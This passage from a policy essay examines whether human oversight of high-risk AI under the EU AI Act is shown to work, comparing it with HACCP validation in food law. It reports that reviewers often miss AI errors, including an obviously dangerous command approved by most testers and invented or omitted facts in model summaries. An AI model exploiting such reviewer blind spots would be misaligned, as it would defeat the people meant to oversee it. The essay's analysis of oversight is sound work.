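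The exemption in the third row could apply for years, because a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model can go on selling others of the same design. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could still sell it to new private employers in 2032 without complying with Article 14, provided it makes no significant change. American food law has no such exemption from annual validation for old juice plants.

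The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities. Some of that support is still missing. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help a company decide whether its system is high-risk, but leave the oversight requirements to later guidelines. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission released this draft on 19 May, after missing a February deadline. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published its own *Human oversight guideline*, which goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

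The standard on human oversight is also a draft. Once the Commission has published the reference to a European standard, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed AI standards, and aim to have the full set available by the end of 2026. The oversight draft appeared in August, and the German consultation on it closed on 7 October.

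The contents list of the draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, Germany's standards body, includes sections on how quickly a person must react, overloaded overseers and cases where nobody could intervene in time. It groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. None of the three is a checkpoint that holds every output until a person approves it, though separate sections cover blocking unreviewed biometric matches and the independence of the people who review such matches.

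Standards committees will therefore decide much of what "effective oversight" means in practice, and their work is hard for outsiders to follow. DIN sells copies of the draft from €105.20. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are made. People whose job applications or benefit claims go through these systems have an interest in the result, but few of them are likely to sit on the committees.

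### Does anyone have to prove that oversight works?

A lawyer could argue that the AI Act already requires something like validation. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively". Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, partly to ensure that it complies with the Act's other requirements, including Article 14. On this reading, a provider that relies on a human reviewer ought to show that reviewers can find the system's errors.

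But Article 14 does not mention a catch rate, and the provider chooses the metrics. The provider could measure the software's accuracy, show that the stop button works, and document the training it recommends. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. The Act does not clearly specify which tests a provider must use.

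The Act's verification requirements are weaker still. Deployers must monitor the system in operation, but the Act does not expressly require them to measure whether their reviewers catch errors. A juice plant would break the law if it never calibrated its thermometer, but a bank might not if it never tested whether its loan reviewers notice mistakes.

Outside checks before sale are also limited. The European Parliament and Council note that, among the uses the Act lists, independent assessment currently applies only to biometric systems. Providers of hiring or credit-scoring systems assess themselves, and authorities can investigate later.

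The draft standard could narrow this gap, since it has a section on testing for automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. The final version will come fairly close to validation in the HACCP sense if it requires tests with realistic errors and reviewers, but not if it only requires a provider to consider the problem and document the result.

### Ben Green's case against oversight mandates

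Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. They over-rely on algorithms, and when they override them, they often make the decision worse. Green also concludes that a legal requirement for oversight gives false reassurance. It helps a government justify using a faulty algorithm and shifts blame for the result from the agency and the developer to the person overseeing the algorithm.

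Much of the evidence from hospitals and AI agents supports the first conclusion. Most of Anthropic's testers approved an obviously dangerous command, even though they had the authority to refuse it and a button for doing so. The second conclusion is harder to test, but the incentive Green describes is real, because adding a reviewer is usually easier than fixing or abandoning a system.

A defender of Article 14 can reply that the Act adds human oversight to its rules about data, accuracy and risk management, and means it especially for risks that remain despite those rules. The Act also identifies over-reliance as a problem and requires overseers to have competence and authority, which addresses some of the complaints about token reviewers. A person who can reverse a decision is also valuable in cases the designers didn't foresee, even if that person is bad at detecting routine errors.

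This reply justifies keeping people with the power to intervene. It does not justify relying on them to catch a particular error without evidence that they can, since people who are aware of over-reliance may still fail to resist it. Green's proposal would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it plans. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. The requirement for justification and evidence is very close to what food law calls validation. Public review and approval go further than HACCP, which gives the public no say over a plant's control points.

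### Is human review of general-purpose AI incoherent?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make the more radical argument that when a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes a whole analysis, the productivity gain and meaningful review often cannot both exist. They base this on British policing. An officer reviewing the output of a narrow tool, such as a risk score, does a different job from the software, adding context it lacks and deciding whether the score makes sense. But to find an error in a whole analysis, the officer must either already know the right analysis, in which case the model wasn't needed, or work it out, which repeats the work the model was supposed to save.

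They also doubt that anyone can reserve careful review for high-stakes uses. An incident summary looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. They would treat a whole pipeline as general-purpose AI if any step in it uses a general-purpose model. They would also pause the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there are ways to evaluate it for specific tasks.

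The best reply is that checking an answer can take much less work than producing it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that a reviewer needs reference information from outside the system's own record. It cites a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Nobody could have recognised the error from the report alone, but anyone could have found it by looking up the judgment, without redoing Deloitte's analysis.

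Suppose an analyst needs eight hours to read and summarise a case file. A model writes a summary with 30 claims, each linked to a page. Checking every claim at four minutes each takes two hours, which saves six and should expose most invented or misquoted facts. But if the model left out a witness who contradicts the main account, checking the claims will not reveal the omission. The analyst has to read the file to be sure that nothing important is missing.

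"Incoherent" is too strong as a general verdict, but Relins and Birks are right about omissions and slanted emphasis, which can matter a great deal in a police file. An organisation could have someone write a random sample of the summaries from scratch to learn how often the model leaves out something important. This would preserve most of the time the model saves, but it would not protect people whose files were outside the sample. If important omissions were common, the police would have little choice but to read every file or stop using the model for this task.

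Relins and Birks also overrate human review of narrow AI. The radiotherapy planner was a specialised tool with well-defined outputs, and physicists reviewing its plans still missed incorrect margins. They too needed suitable reference information.

### Why a reviewer is not a pasteuriser

A law that copied HACCP for human checkpoints would run into difficulty because human review is less consistent than heat treatment and harder to monitor. Apple juice at 71.1 °C loses bacteria at about the same rate whenever it is heated. A thermometer shows at once when the temperature drops, and a valve can send the juice back for another pass. A reviewer's catch rate changes with the type of error, the workload and how rare errors are, and no instrument shows when attention has dropped.

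Validation also goes out of date sooner for an AI model than for juice production, because the bacteria in juice change slowly, while a new version of a model may make mistakes that its reviewers have not learned to spot. Food microbiologists have a fairly settled list of hazards for apple juice, but nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong in a general-purpose model's summary.

A higher catch rate also takes more testing to prove. If reviewers catch all of 29 planted errors, a company can be 95% confident that their catch rate is at least 90%, assuming that the errors are typical and each is an independent test. To show a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, they would have to catch all of 299. The company would have to test each important type of error separately and repeat the tests as the work changed.

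These differences weaken the comparison but don't defeat it, because HACCP plans already include human judgement. Workers at a juice plant may sort out rotten apples by eye. In American slaughterhouses, employees examine carcasses for visible faeces, and none is allowed. Government inspectors then examine a sample of the same carcasses for anything the employees missed, because the law doesn't assume that these workers are as reliable as a thermometer.

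The Commission still has to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. It cannot use them to create new duties, but it could explain that a provider who relies on a reviewer to control a serious risk should measure how often reviewers catch that type of error. It could also advise deployers to repeat the measurement with their own staff at their normal workload.
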